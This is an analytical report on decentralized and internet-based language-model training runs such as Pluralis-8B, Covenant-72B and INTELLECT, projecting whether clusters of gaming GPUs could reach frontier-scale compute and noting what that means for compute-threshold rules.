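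The copies still drifted apart between rounds, slightly faster than their average moved. Avraham and colleagues suggest that averaging every 10 steps might have worked better. Drift also limits how far a network of this kind can grow by adding copies. The tail was the slowest stage throughout, but the team chose not to add nodes to it because they expected the harm from extra drift to outweigh the gain in speed.

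### Routing around failed nodes

Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting those who came back. In an ordinary cluster each departure would stop the run. Agora's trainers check about every 30 seconds which nodes are online, send more sequences to the faster ones and skip any that don't respond. The trainer stores the input to each stage and the node recomputes the rest when the gradients arrive, so nodes keep nothing between the forward and backward passes. When a node vanishes, the run loses only the sequences that node was working on and any gradients it had not yet used.

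The backward pass has to run on the same node as the forward pass, because another node's copy of the stage has slightly different weights and would calculate the wrong gradient. In a test with a 1B model, running the backward pass on a randomly chosen node left the training loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, a very large difference.

Newcomers are a bigger problem than departures. A contributor's downloaded copy of a stage is usually out of date by the time it arrives, and averaging it in would set the others back. New nodes therefore spend 400 steps only receiving averages, then 100 steps processing text without affecting anyone else's weights. At 49 seconds per step, it takes nearly seven hours before a new node contributes fully. If all 669 joins went through the first phase, that phase took about 7 percent of the contributors' total time.

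Nodes that fail two of three consecutive averaging rounds remove themselves. The researchers based this rule on a test with a 1B-parameter model, in which they made nodes fail on purpose. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 percent of the expected nodes completed a round, and recovered once the faulty nodes were gone. In the real run, nearly all the weights due for averaging reached Pluralis's nodes, but contributors often didn't receive part of the averaged result, in which case they kept their own values until the next round.

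### Utilization and the 63 percent claim

At 170,000 tokens per second, the network did 6 × 8.6×10⁹ × 170,000 ≈ 8,800 TFLOP/s of useful work. The pooled cards had a combined BF16 peak of 39,749 TFLOP/s during the fastest part of the run, so the MFU was about 22 percent. Avraham and colleagues give 24.2 percent because they also count attention. Puro-2B's cards, which were all at one site, averaged 62 percent of their precision-weighted peak.

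Most of the lost utilization was in the body stages, where MFU was around 20 percent, compared with 39 percent in the head and 36 percent in the tail. The body stages had spare capacity so that departing nodes would not slow the whole pipeline. Their cards also waited for data. For a typical body node, the wait per batch was half as long as the computation, but for fast cards on slow connections it was longer than the computation.

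Rated speed was therefore a poor predictor of how much work a contributor's card did. The L40S, a datacentre card rated at 362 TFLOP/s, processed 108 batches a minute, while the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card rated at 504 TFLOP/s, processed 95. Bandwidth above the 200 Mbit/s minimum made no difference. Throughput fell from 98 batches a minute for nodes with the shortest network delays to 58 for those with the longest, though the latter group also had more gaming cards and no L40S cards.

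The paper's headline efficiency figure is 63 percent of a centralized H100 baseline, measured in tokens per second per TFLOP/s of rated BF16 speed. This is not an MFU. According to the Pluralis dashboard for the run, Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens per second per TFLOP/s and an 8B Llama model on eight H100s processed 6.74, a ratio of 62 or 63 percent depending on rounding.

That baseline is not especially efficient. By the 6ND rule, 6.74 tokens per TFLOP is an MFU of about 32 percent for an 8B model. The dashboard lists 40 percent, presumably because it includes attention. The internet run would compare less well with a better-tuned H100 cluster. But Pluralis-8B is slightly larger than the Llama model, so each token took more computation, and adjusting for this raises the ratio to about 67 percent.

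The pooled cards had the peak speed of 40 H100s. About 26 H100s running at the baseline's efficiency, or slightly more than three eight-card servers, would have trained the model just as fast. Losing a third or more of the hardware's potential is a good result for cards that communicate over the internet, but the pool was small by datacentre standards.

### Comparison with the centralized reference run

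To test whether unreliable hardware had harmed learning, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster of identical GPUs. The two loss curves stayed close, with the reference slightly lower. Pluralis-8B's curve was more jagged early on and was disturbed around step 40,000, when many contributors left at once. It recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention and ended at a loss of 2.41.

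This comparison is good evidence about the effects of failures, uneven hardware and missed averages. However, the reference model used the same restricted layers and sparse averaging, so any loss of quality from those methods would have affected both models. The comparison therefore cannot show how Pluralis-8B would have performed against a standard 8B model trained conventionally on the same text.

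The reference also stopped after 27,000 steps, less than half of Pluralis-8B's 60,000, so any gap that opened later would not appear. Pluralis-8B itself stopped well short of the 154,900 steps in its learning-rate schedule, enough for about 1.3 trillion tokens. It therefore missed the noticeable improvement that models usually make as the learning rate falls towards the end of a schedule. The team aimed to match centralized training rather than to produce a strong model, so it judged the run mainly by its loss.

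### Who supplied the computation

Avraham and colleagues describe the contributor nodes as "predominantly consumer GPUs". A 19 May 2026 snapshot of the Pluralis dashboard attributes 92 percent of the computing power to Pluralis and 8 percent to contributors. Both statements are defensible, but neither gives the share of computing power that came from gaming cards.

The dashboard snapshot is from the very start of public participation. It showed 61 nodes with a combined peak of 28,420 TFLOP/s, which is consistent with about 52 Pluralis nodes and nine from contributors. Only Pluralis's own nodes took part in the first 5,000 steps, and the main wave of 107 joins came on 20 May. Contributors filled all 60 places within two days of admissions opening and kept them filled for the remaining five weeks.

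Of the 330 contributor nodes, 55 percent were gaming cards (RTX 4090s or 5090s), 22 percent were L40S cards, and 23 percent were RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, which are "consumer" cards only in a loose sense. Gaming cards were a smaller share of the nodes online at any one time, at about 49 percent in late May and 40 percent by late June, as RTX 4090s dropped out and faster cards replaced them.

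The shares of computing power have to be worked out from the stage totals. Pluralis had eight nodes in the head with a combined peak of 4,030 TFLOP/s, and 16 in the tail with 8,061. Both come to 504 TFLOP/s per node, the rating of an RTX PRO 6000. It also had four nodes in each body stage. If those were the same model, its 44 nodes had about 22,200 TFLOP/s, and contributors supplied the rest. Applying the late-May mix of cards to 60 contributors gives the following estimate:

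| Owner and type of card | Nodes online | Peak BF16, TFLOP/s | Share of pooled peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis, apparently RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 22,200 | 56% |
| Contributors, workstation and datacentre cards | about 31 | 12,300 | 31% |
| Contributors, gaming cards | about 29 | 5,300 | 13% |

Gaming cards made up an estimated 12 percent of the late-June mix. The estimate is fairly consistent, because the individual card ratings add up to within 2 percent of the contributors' total.

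The gaming cards' share of the work was probably lower still. Each body stage processed about 2,500 sequences a minute. An average contributor processed about 80 batches a minute, most of them a single sequence, so the 12 contributors in a stage did about 40 percent of its work and Pluralis's four nodes did the rest. The body stages account for slightly less than 60 percent of the model's computation, so contributors did roughly a quarter of the total. Gaming cards were about half of the contributors and slower than average, so they did perhaps a tenth of the useful computation in Pluralis-8B.

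Not all the contributed cards were in people's homes, either. Pluralis' *Agora Client*, the guide for contributors, points to instructions for running the software on machines rented from AWS, RunPod and other cloud companies, and recommends using machines in North America to keep delays short. The median contributor's machine had 504 GB of main memory, which is typical of a server and far more than a gaming PC has.

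The size of the network was partly Pluralis's choice. It admitted 208 of the 612 clients that asked to join, and refused most of the others because the run was full. It also excluded datacentre GPUs other than the L40S, to show that the method did not depend on them.

### Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-13B

Pluralis' other two public runs were much shorter. Its page *What is Agora?* lists Node0-7.5B, from September 2025, with 36.6 billion tokens, and Pluralis-13B, from September 2026, with 62.4 billion. Both used about five tokens per parameter, compared with 58 for Pluralis-8B, so neither is a fully trained model. The page also lists 531.8 billion tokens for Pluralis-8B instead of 500 billion, but the paper's 60,000 steps of 8.4 million tokens support the lower figure.

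Node0-7.5B had more cards than any other run in this record. Snewin reports over 1,700 consumer GPUs and 303 active participants in just over three weeks, many of them with less than 100 Mbit/s. The network averaged at most about 20,000 tokens per second, roughly a seventh of Pluralis-8B's 40-day average. Participants came and went, so the 1,700 is evidently a total for the whole run. Only 78 participants contributed more than 10¹⁸ FLOP each, an amount an RTX 4090 would complete in about eight hours at 20 percent of its peak.

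The software was also slower. Node0 already used subspace networks, but its nodes exchanged gradients, compressed 64-fold, at every step and had to wait for each exchange to finish. The exchanges often failed, and some nodes averaged with only 10 percent of their peers. The main change for Pluralis-8B was to replace these exchanges with occasional averaging in the background.

Pluralis-13B tested a new design in which nodes pass activations directly to one another instead of through trainers. This removes an extra network hop at every stage boundary, which should help most where network delay is the bottleneck.

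None of these runs had strong protection against sabotage. Agora checks that a joining node runs unmodified software and can ban an account, but Pluralis' *Agora* overview lists defences against deliberately disruptive peers as future work.

### Covenant-72B and whole-model copies

The largest model trained over the internet was not trained on gaming cards. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe pretraining a 72B model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took 4.8×10²³ FLOP, 18 times as much as Pluralis-8B. They expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, which are datacentre GPUs one generation newer than the H100. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, an announcement from early in the run, gives the same minimum but adds "or equivalent". An average of 16.9 participants contributed at a time, so the run had about 135 B200s or more.

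Covenant-72B's hardware requirement follows from its training method, one of a family that began with DiLoCo. In these methods, each site trains a complete copy of the model alone for many steps. The sites then average their weight changes and resume from the same updated weights. This greatly reduces communication, but every site must be able to train the whole model. Eight B200s have enough memory for a 72B model's training state, which would fill nearly fifty 24 GB gaming cards.

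DiLoCo reduces communication between nodes, but the model learns somewhat less from the same amount of computation. The forum post *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes a test by the company Prime Intellect in which four nodes trained a 1.1B-parameter model and communicated only every 125 steps. They needed 20 percent more computation to match a model trained in a single cluster. Prime Intellect then used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10B-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s.

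Covenant-72B's version, SparseLoCo, also compresses what the sites send. One round works as follows:

1. Each participant trains its copy for 30 steps and subtracts the new weights from the old ones. The result is its proposed change.
2. It adds whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds, reduced by 5 percent each round.
3. From every block of 4,096 numbers it sends only the 64 largest, rounded to 2 bits each, and stores the remainder for later rounds.
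4. Everyone downloads the selected participants' changes, averages them and applies the result.

Each number sent also needs 12 bits to mark its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. A complete update for the 72B model is then about 2 GB.

Lidin and colleagues report a compute utilization (the share of time spent computing) of 94.5 percent, based on 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round. INTELLECT-1's figure was 82 percent. This measure has little to do with MFU. For a participant with eight B200s, 30 steps in 20 minutes works out to about 530 TFLOP/s per GPU, roughly a quarter of the chip's rated BF16 speed.

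The 70 seconds are also hard to reconcile with the stated connection limits of 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes more than two minutes and downloading 19 other updates takes about ten. Either the links were faster or the limits applied to each GPU separately.

The finished model is respectable by 2023 standards. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but it did worse than Llama on several common-sense tests. Anyone with the hardware could join the run, and a scoring system chose which updates to use by measuring whether they reduced the model's error.

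| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP by the 6ND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s | 10B | 1 trillion | 6.0×10²² |
| Node0-7.5B | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs in total | 7.5B | 36.6 billion | 1.6×10²¹ |
| Covenant-72B | About 135 or more B200s at a time | 72B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | About 104 GPUs at a time, 24 to 29 of them gaming cards | 8.6B | 500 billion | 2.6×10²² |
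| Pluralis-13B | Mixed contributed GPUs | 13B | 62.4 billion | 4.9×10²¹ |

The runs that reached the highest totals kept a complete copy of the model at each site, and they used datacentre servers. People with one or two gaming cards each can join such a run only if the model is small. Splitting a larger model among them requires something like the constant traffic between stages in Agora.

### Reinforcement learning on contributed cards

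Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better than pretraining because most of the work is generating answers, which a machine can do for several minutes without communicating with the others. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used contributed machines in this way to further train QwQ-32B, an existing 32B reasoning model, on mathematics and programming problems.

For each round, relay servers sent the current weights to the contributors, a 62 GB download that took 14 minutes on average. The contributed machines then wrote 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 problems. Validators run by Prime Intellect recalculated parts of the work to check that contributors had used the correct weights. A central cluster trusted by the company did all the weight updates.

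Answers therefore came from weights at least two rounds old. In a preliminary test on a 1.5B model, delays of up to four rounds did no visible harm, so slow connections were tolerable.

Generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates, so contributors, who calculated no gradients, supplied roughly four fifths of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer-grade GPUs can generate the answers, but some contributors had full servers of H100s, and the paper does not break the total down by card. A machine would need at least three 24 GB gaming cards just to hold the weights.

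*RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi) reports the same division of labour on even less powerful hardware. Fourteen Macs in four countries wrote the answers, and a single B200 trained an existing 8.3-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on questions about biomedical papers rose from 29 to 63 percent.

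## From 96 cards to a frontier run: the arithmetic and where it breaks

No published run has finished training a large model on a large cluster of gaming cards. The completed runs used few cards or small models, and the tests with larger models lasted only minutes. The MFU figures in the table are relative to different peak FLOPS values.

| Run | Cards | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | TFLOP/s per card | MFU and its basis |
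|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | 8 RTX 2080 Ti | 117M | 262B | 1.8×10²⁰ | 19 | 33%, 16-bit peak |
| Schultheis and Alistarh's model | 4 RTX 4090 | 1.5B | 30B | 2.7×10²⁰ | 160 | 60%, weighted FP8 and BF16 |
| Puro-2B, Phase 1 | 24 RTX 5090 | 2B | 439B | 5.1×10²¹ | 238 | 73%, weighted FP8 and BF16 |
| Puro-2B, Phase 2 | 96 RTX 5090 | 2B | 960B | 1.1×10²² | 192 | 59%, weighted FP8 and BF16 |
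| Pluralis-8B | About 104 mixed GPUs | 8.6B | 500B | 2.6×10²² | 85 | 22%, BF16 peak |
| Merak, speed test | 8 RTX 3090 | 2.5B | – | – | 15 | 21%, 16-bit peak |
| LLMQ, speed test | 4 RTX 4090 | 32B | – | – | 163 | 51%, weighted FP8 and BF16 |
| MEPipe, speed test | 64 RTX 4090 | 34B | – | – | 97 | 59%, 16-bit peak |

Pluralis-8B used the most computation, but gaming cards did perhaps a tenth of it. Puro-2B is therefore the better starting point for a projection.

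### The computation behind the largest models

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or 30,000 times as much as Puro-2B. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, or 60,000 times as much as Puro-2B, according to a New York Times figure cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Even Covenant-72B, the largest run over the internet, used a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, and it ran on datacentre GPUs.

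The frontier figures are rough. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates training computation from a model's benchmark scores, and it marks some results as speculative, such as 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that the companies know the true totals and could publish them right away. The gap is so large that an error of a factor of two or three would hardly matter.

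The frontier is also moving. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a 30,000-fold gap equals more than six years of growth. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would match the frontier of early 2025. Grok 3, released that February, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

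### Cards and power at constant speed

The simplest projection assumes that every card keeps the speed it had in Puro-2B's second phase. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one RTX 5090 would do

192×10¹² × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 1.66×10²¹ FLOP

Dividing the size of the run by this number gives the number of cards. The table repeats the calculation with Pluralis-8B's 22 percent utilization, which would be about 46 TFLOP/s on an RTX 5090. Power is calculated at the rated maximum of 575 W per card.

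| Total FLOP in 100 days | Cards at Puro-2B's speed | Power, MW | Cards at internet efficiency | Power, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 600 | 0.35 | 2,500 | 1.4 |
| 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 3.5 | 25,000 | 14 |
| 10²⁶ | 60,000 | 35 | 250,000 | 140 |
| 5×10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 300,000 | 170 | 1.25 million | 720 |
| 10²⁷ (GPT-6 Astra) | 600,000 | 350 | 2.5 million | 1,400 |

Processors, network switches and cooling would draw additional power. Cards that spend much of their time waiting for data would draw less than the maximum, so the last column is probably too high for the cards themselves.

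By this arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP looks affordable for a state. At the launch price, 60,000 cards would cost $120 million. Together they have the same peak BF16 throughput as about 12,700 H100s, which is less than 2 percent of the 700,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI gives for the largest known AI data centre.

A longer run would need fewer cards. Epoch AI judges runs longer than about nine months a poor choice, because a developer could start later with better hardware and methods. In nine months, 22,000 cards could do 10²⁶ FLOP and about 110,000 could match Grok 4's training compute, if their speed held.

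But speed per card already fell by 19 percent between 24 and 96 cards. Every kind of cluster loses speed per card at some size. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models three-month runs on H100s and finds that utilization starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Above 10³¹ FLOP, delays in passing data would make a run impossible at any cost. The model is theoretical and leans optimistic; for example, it assumes that chips use their fast internal memory perfectly. Gaming cards reach the same kinds of limits in much smaller runs.

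### Fitting a 400B model on 32 GB cards

By the 6ND rule, 10²⁶ FLOP would train a dense model with 400 billion parameters on about 42 trillion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model's training state is 6.4 TB. That would fill the memory of 200 RTX 5090s and leave no room for activations, whereas Puro-2B's training state would fit on one card.

A layer of a typical model has about 12 × d² parameters, where d is the model's internal width. With a width of 16,384, a 400B model has about 124 layers of 3.2 billion parameters each. The training state for one layer takes 52 GB, which is more than one card can hold, so a pipeline that gives each card whole layers needs another way to save memory.

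Sharding the optimizer state solves this with little overhead. If several hundred copies of the model train in parallel, the cards that hold the same layer can divide its master weights and AdamW averages among themselves. Each card then needs about 13 GB for the layer's 16-bit weights and gradients, plus a small share of the rest. A card can therefore hold one layer, and a copy of the model takes 124 cards.

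### Too few sequences for 60,000 cards

The number of tokens per training step is a harder limit. A step of 16 million tokens, about twice as many as in the Pluralis-8B run, would contain only about 3,900 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Data parallelism can't use more copies of the model than there are sequences in a step. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) also describes this limit.

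With 124 cards per copy, 60,000 cards hold 484 copies, and each copy gets 8 sequences per step. The pipeline formula gives an idle share of

(124 − 1) / (8 + 124 − 1) = 94 percent

Longer or shorter pipelines would not change this much. With n cards in pipelines of p stages, there are n/p copies. A batch of B sequences gives each of them m = B × p / n. Substituting this into the formula shows that the cards are busy for a share of about

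B / (B + n)

Pipeline length almost cancels out, because shorter pipelines fill faster but leave more copies of the model to share the same batch. The next table applies this to the card counts from the simple projection.

| Target | Cards | Share of time busy | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 600 | 87% | 115 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6,000 | 39% | 8 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 60,000 | 6% | 4.5 years |
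| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 300,000 | 1.3% | 21 years |

These times are slightly overestimated, because Puro-2B's 192 TFLOP/s already accounts for some pipeline idle time. The pattern still holds, though, and MEPipe's small-batch test on 64 RTX 4090s confirmed the pipeline formula.

Buying more cards hardly helps, because a cluster of any size does at most the work of 3,900 cards that are always busy, or about 6.5×10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. The simple projection is therefore reasonably accurate at 10²⁴ FLOP, well off at 10²⁵ and completely wrong at 10²⁶.

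Better pipeline schedules don't solve the problem, because they need more than the 8 microbatches available here. Narayanan and colleagues reduce idle time by giving each card several separate groups of layers, so that every sequence passes through the pipeline more than once. Their schedule requires at least as many microbatches as stages, which here means 124. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that removes the idle time entirely by postponing part of the backward pass, but it needs at least 2p − 1 microbatches for p stages, or 247 in this case.

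### Full sharding over a 20 GB/s link

FSDP avoids pipelines but requires every card to fetch all of the model's weights. A 400B model's weights take 800 GB in 16 bits. Each card would fetch them once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then send a similar amount of gradients, for a total of 2.4 TB per step.

These transfers would take 120 seconds at 20 GB/s, about the all-reduce speed Luo and colleagues measured across three servers. The arithmetic for a 16-million-token step would take 60,000 cards 3.3 seconds, so the cards would be computing less than 3 percent of the time, even if the network stayed that fast in a cluster 2,500 times as large.

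As with offloading, the size of the model cancels out. Each parameter costs 6 bytes of traffic per step and 6 FLOP per token, so the two times are equal when a card processes

192×10¹² / 20×10⁹ = 9,600 tokens per step

A batch of 16 million tokens is enough for about 1,700 such cards. At 64 GB/s, the most a PCIe 5.0 connection can carry in each direction, it would be enough for 5,300. Full sharding suits clusters of hundreds of gaming cards, or a few thousand with an excellent network.

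The same effect occurs on datacentre GPUs. Narayanan and colleagues compared full sharding with a combination of data, pipeline and tensor parallelism on models of 175 and 530 billion parameters. The combination was 70 percent faster because it sent less data between servers.

### Cutting the work into smaller pieces

The same batch can keep more cards busy if several cards work on each sequence at once. With tensor parallelism inside each server, eight cards form one pipeline stage. Slicing sequences, as MEPipe does, gives the pipeline more pieces to work on, though each layer then runs somewhat slower.

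| Method on 60,000 cards | Pieces of text per step | Pipeline positions | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequences, one card per position | 3,900 | 60,000 | 6% |
| Eight slices per sequence | 31,000 | 60,000 | 34% |
| Tensor parallelism within each server | 3,900 | 7,500 | 34% |
| Both together | 31,000 | 7,500 | 81% |

Splitting up the work makes the matrices smaller, and a chip that multiplies small matrices spends more of its time fetching numbers from its own memory. Gaming cards handle small matrices better than the H100 does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 running in 8-bit precision needs square matrices with about 900 rows and columns to keep its arithmetic units busy. By the same method, an RTX 5090 needs only about 350 because its memory bandwidth is high relative to its arithmetic speed, so slices of 512 tokens are still long enough.

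Tensor parallelism requires the cards to exchange data within each layer. For the 400B model, each sequence requires 496 all-reduces of 134 MB each. At the 27 GB/s that Luo and colleagues measured among the eight cards of one server, these take 4.3 seconds. The arithmetic takes the same eight cards 6.4 seconds. If the software can't overlap the two, the cards spend 40 percent of their time waiting for communication.

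That overhead is large, but much smaller than for a 7B model, where the transfers took longer than the arithmetic. The arithmetic in a layer grows with the square of its width, while the traffic grows only in proportion to it. Large models are therefore better suited to tensor parallelism over slow links than the small models that most researchers have tested on gaming cards.

If each layer were split across 16 cards in two servers, the exchanges for one sequence would take about 6.3 seconds at 20 GB/s, about twice the 3.2 seconds needed for the arithmetic. This limits growth, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that the most efficient way to enlarge a very large cluster is to increase tensor parallelism faster than the other forms of parallelism. In a simplified version of their model, a cluster 100 times as large would split each layer across 10 times as many GPUs, but use only about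 three times as many pipeline stages and three times as many copies of the network.

Combining these methods works well on datacentre hardware. Narayanan and colleagues used tensor parallelism inside servers, pipeline parallelism between servers and data parallelism for the rest. Training a one-trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, they measured 163 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 52 percent of peak, and estimated that a full run would take about three months. But each of their servers had NVLink and eight InfiniBand adapters, while Puro-2B's servers had one adapter each. Even on the A100 cluster, poor combinations of the methods cut speed by up to half.

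### Larger batches

If 3,900 sequences are too few, each step can use more, up to a point. The gradient calculated from a batch of text is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. More text reduces the noise, but beyond what is called the critical batch size, the estimate is already good enough that additional text in the same step is largely wasted.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an earlier approximation for how much one step reduces the model's error:

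ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_crit / b)

Here b is the batch size, b_crit is the critical batch size and ΔL_max is the improvement from one step with an infinitely large batch. At b = b_crit, a step achieves half of ΔL_max. The number of tokens needed to reach a given error is therefore proportional to b + b_crit.

Suppose the critical batch size is 16 million tokens. Raising the batch fifteenfold, to 60,000 sequences, would keep the cards busy 50 percent of the time instead of 6 percent, but the run would need eight times as many tokens and finish no sooner. The best compromise on 60,000 cards is about 63 million tokens per step, which keeps the cards 3.3 times as busy but requires 2.5 times as many tokens, for a net speed gain of 35 percent.

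Larger batches help much more if the critical batch size grows as the model improves. There is good reason to expect this, because the closer a model gets to predicting text as well as possible, the more examples it takes to detect which changes would still improve it. On this basis, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph predict that the critical batch size grows with roughly the sixth root of training computation, though they also cite researchers who report a different relationship.

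Nobody has published a critical batch size for Puro-2B. If its 6.3 million tokens per step were close to the critical size, the sixth-root rule would give a critical batch of 27 million tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to keep 60,000 cards busy 10 percent of the time with pipeline and data parallelism alone. A cube-root rule would give 115 million tokens and keep the cards busy 32 percent of the time. Uncertainty about the critical batch size affects the projection more than any property of the cards.

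### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic because they use only some of their parameters for each token. They also allow the work to be divided by putting different experts on different cards. Avraham and colleagues note that DeepSeek spread DeepSeek-V3's experts 64 ways and avoided tensor parallelism because its GPUs had reduced NVLink bandwidth. DeepSeek also limited how many servers each token could be sent to. A developer with gaming cards would have the same reasons to choose this design.

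The saving in arithmetic doesn't reduce the memory needed or the volume of gradients exchanged. The full training state of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B would fill nearly 120 RTX 5090s, the same number as for a dense model of its size. After each step, the cards would also have to exchange gradients for all 235 billion parameters, but they would have done less than a tenth of the dense model's arithmetic, so communication would take up a larger share of the time.

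Each expert also processes only a fraction of the batch, which makes its matrix multiplications smaller. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that sparse models might tolerate larger batches, which would compensate. In the one measurement on gaming cards, RoundPipe's LoRA test on the Qwen model ran only 3.8 times as fast on eight cards as on one.

### Infrequent synchronization and faster networks

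Infrequent averaging, as in DiLoCo, removes nearly all the traffic between groups of cards, but it doesn't give the cards more text to process. Suppose there are 16 groups of 3,750 cards, and each group trains its own copy of the 400B model with data and pipeline parallelism. If the groups divide the 16-million-token batch, each gets 244 sequences and its cards are idle 94 percent of the time, the same as before.

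If each group has its own 16-million-token batch, the cards are busy about half the time. But the groups together then process 256 million tokens per step, and the benefit depends on how much of what each copy learns survives averaging. Prime Intellect's small test already showed some loss with four copies. Nobody has published a test in which groups of gaming cards each train their own copy of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

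Faster networks would speed up transfers between GPUs, but they cannot raise the card's own bandwidth limit or the number of sequences in a batch. Luo and colleagues expect a larger gain from direct network access to GPU memory in a server with one network adapter for each processor, instead of one for both. They also suggest that a PCIe switch between the cards and the processor could bring transfers closer to the card's 64 GB/s limit. An H100's NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction.

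### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with everything combined

The most favourable design for 60,000 cards uses tensor parallelism within every server, pipelines of 16 servers and 469 copies of the 400B model, and splits each sequence into eight slices. Training on 42 trillion tokens takes 2.6 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the run would have to complete a step every 3.3 seconds.

Pipeline idle time raises this to about 4.1 seconds. If the exchanges within layers don't overlap with the arithmetic, it becomes 6.9 seconds. Each card must also exchange gradients for its 3.1 billion parameters with the other copies, so a server sends about 100 GB per step. This takes 2 seconds at the full 50 GB/s of one adapter and 5 seconds at 20 GB/s.

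| Assumption about communication | Seconds per step | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Free, with no pipeline idle time | 3.3 | 100 days |
| Fully hidden behind arithmetic | 4.1 | 4 months |
| Not hidden, adapters at full speed | 8.9 | 9 months |
| Not hidden, adapters at 20 GB/s | 11.9 | 12 months |

By this estimate, 60,000 gaming cards could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in between four months and a year. The estimate optimistically assumes that a network of 7,500 servers would work as well as a network of three, that the layers would divide evenly and that nothing would break.

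Matching Grok 4 is much harder. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5×10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a dense model of about 2 trillion parameters. With the same methods and batch size, 300,000 cards would be busy 45 percent of the time, so the run would take more than seven months even if all communication were overlapped with computation. A larger batch would shorten the run if the critical batch size allowed it.

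### Hardware failures

Interruptions become more frequent as a cluster grows. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty GPUs or memory. That is about one interruption for every 2,100 days of GPU use. MEPipe's developers used a log from about a thousand A100s, which shows one for every 500 days or so.

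| Cards | Time between failures at the H100 rate | At the A100 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 22 days | 5 days |
| 600 | 3.5 days | 20 hours |
| 6,000 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 60,000 | 51 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 300,000 | 10 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

The time lost to failures depends on how quickly the cluster recovers. Suppose it saves its state every five minutes and takes five minutes to restart. An average failure then wastes 7.5 minutes, including the work lost since the last save. With 60,000 cards, failures would waste about 15 percent of the time at the H100 failure rate and more than 60 percent at the A100 rate.

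None of these runs provides a failure rate for gaming cards. Puro-2B's training took about 940 GPU-days, over which H100s would average 0.4 failures. Even if gaming cards failed five times as often, they would average only about two, so the run's success is almost no evidence of their reliability at scale. In the Pluralis-8B run, nodes left 607 times, roughly once for every 3.4 days a node was online, but many of them may have been working properly when their owners disconnected them.

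Pluralis-8B's software kept training when nodes went missing by skipping them. A similar design could drop one of the 469 copies while technicians replaced a card, slowing the cluster by 0.2 percent. The remaining copies would all have to count the same gradients, and the spare servers would have to load the current weights. No one has demonstrated this with ordinary synchronous training on gaming cards.

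### How far the measurements reach

The 10²⁶ projection depends on measurements from much smaller clusters, arithmetic that extends them and several guesses about what happens in between.

| Part of the projection | Largest measurement on gaming cards | Calculated for 10²⁶ FLOP | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | 96 cards in 12 servers | 60,000 cards in 7,500 servers | Network speed survives the growth |
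| Completed model | 2B parameters | 400B parameters | FP8 training stays stable on these cards |
| Tensor parallelism | Speed tests on up to 64 RTX 3090s | 40% of working time lost if transfers don't overlap | Software hides most of the transfers |
| Slicing sequences | Speed test on 64 RTX 4090s | 81% busy together with tensor parallelism | The two methods combine without large losses |
| Batch size | 6.3 million tokens | 16 million tokens | The model still learns efficiently at this size |
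| Reliability | No failure rate | A failure every 12 to 51 minutes | Gaming cards are as reliable as datacentre GPUs |

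## What the record means for verifying limits on AI training

Most existing and proposed limits on AI training depend on a run's total computation, regardless of the type of chip used. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarizes two such laws. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to meet transparency rules, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

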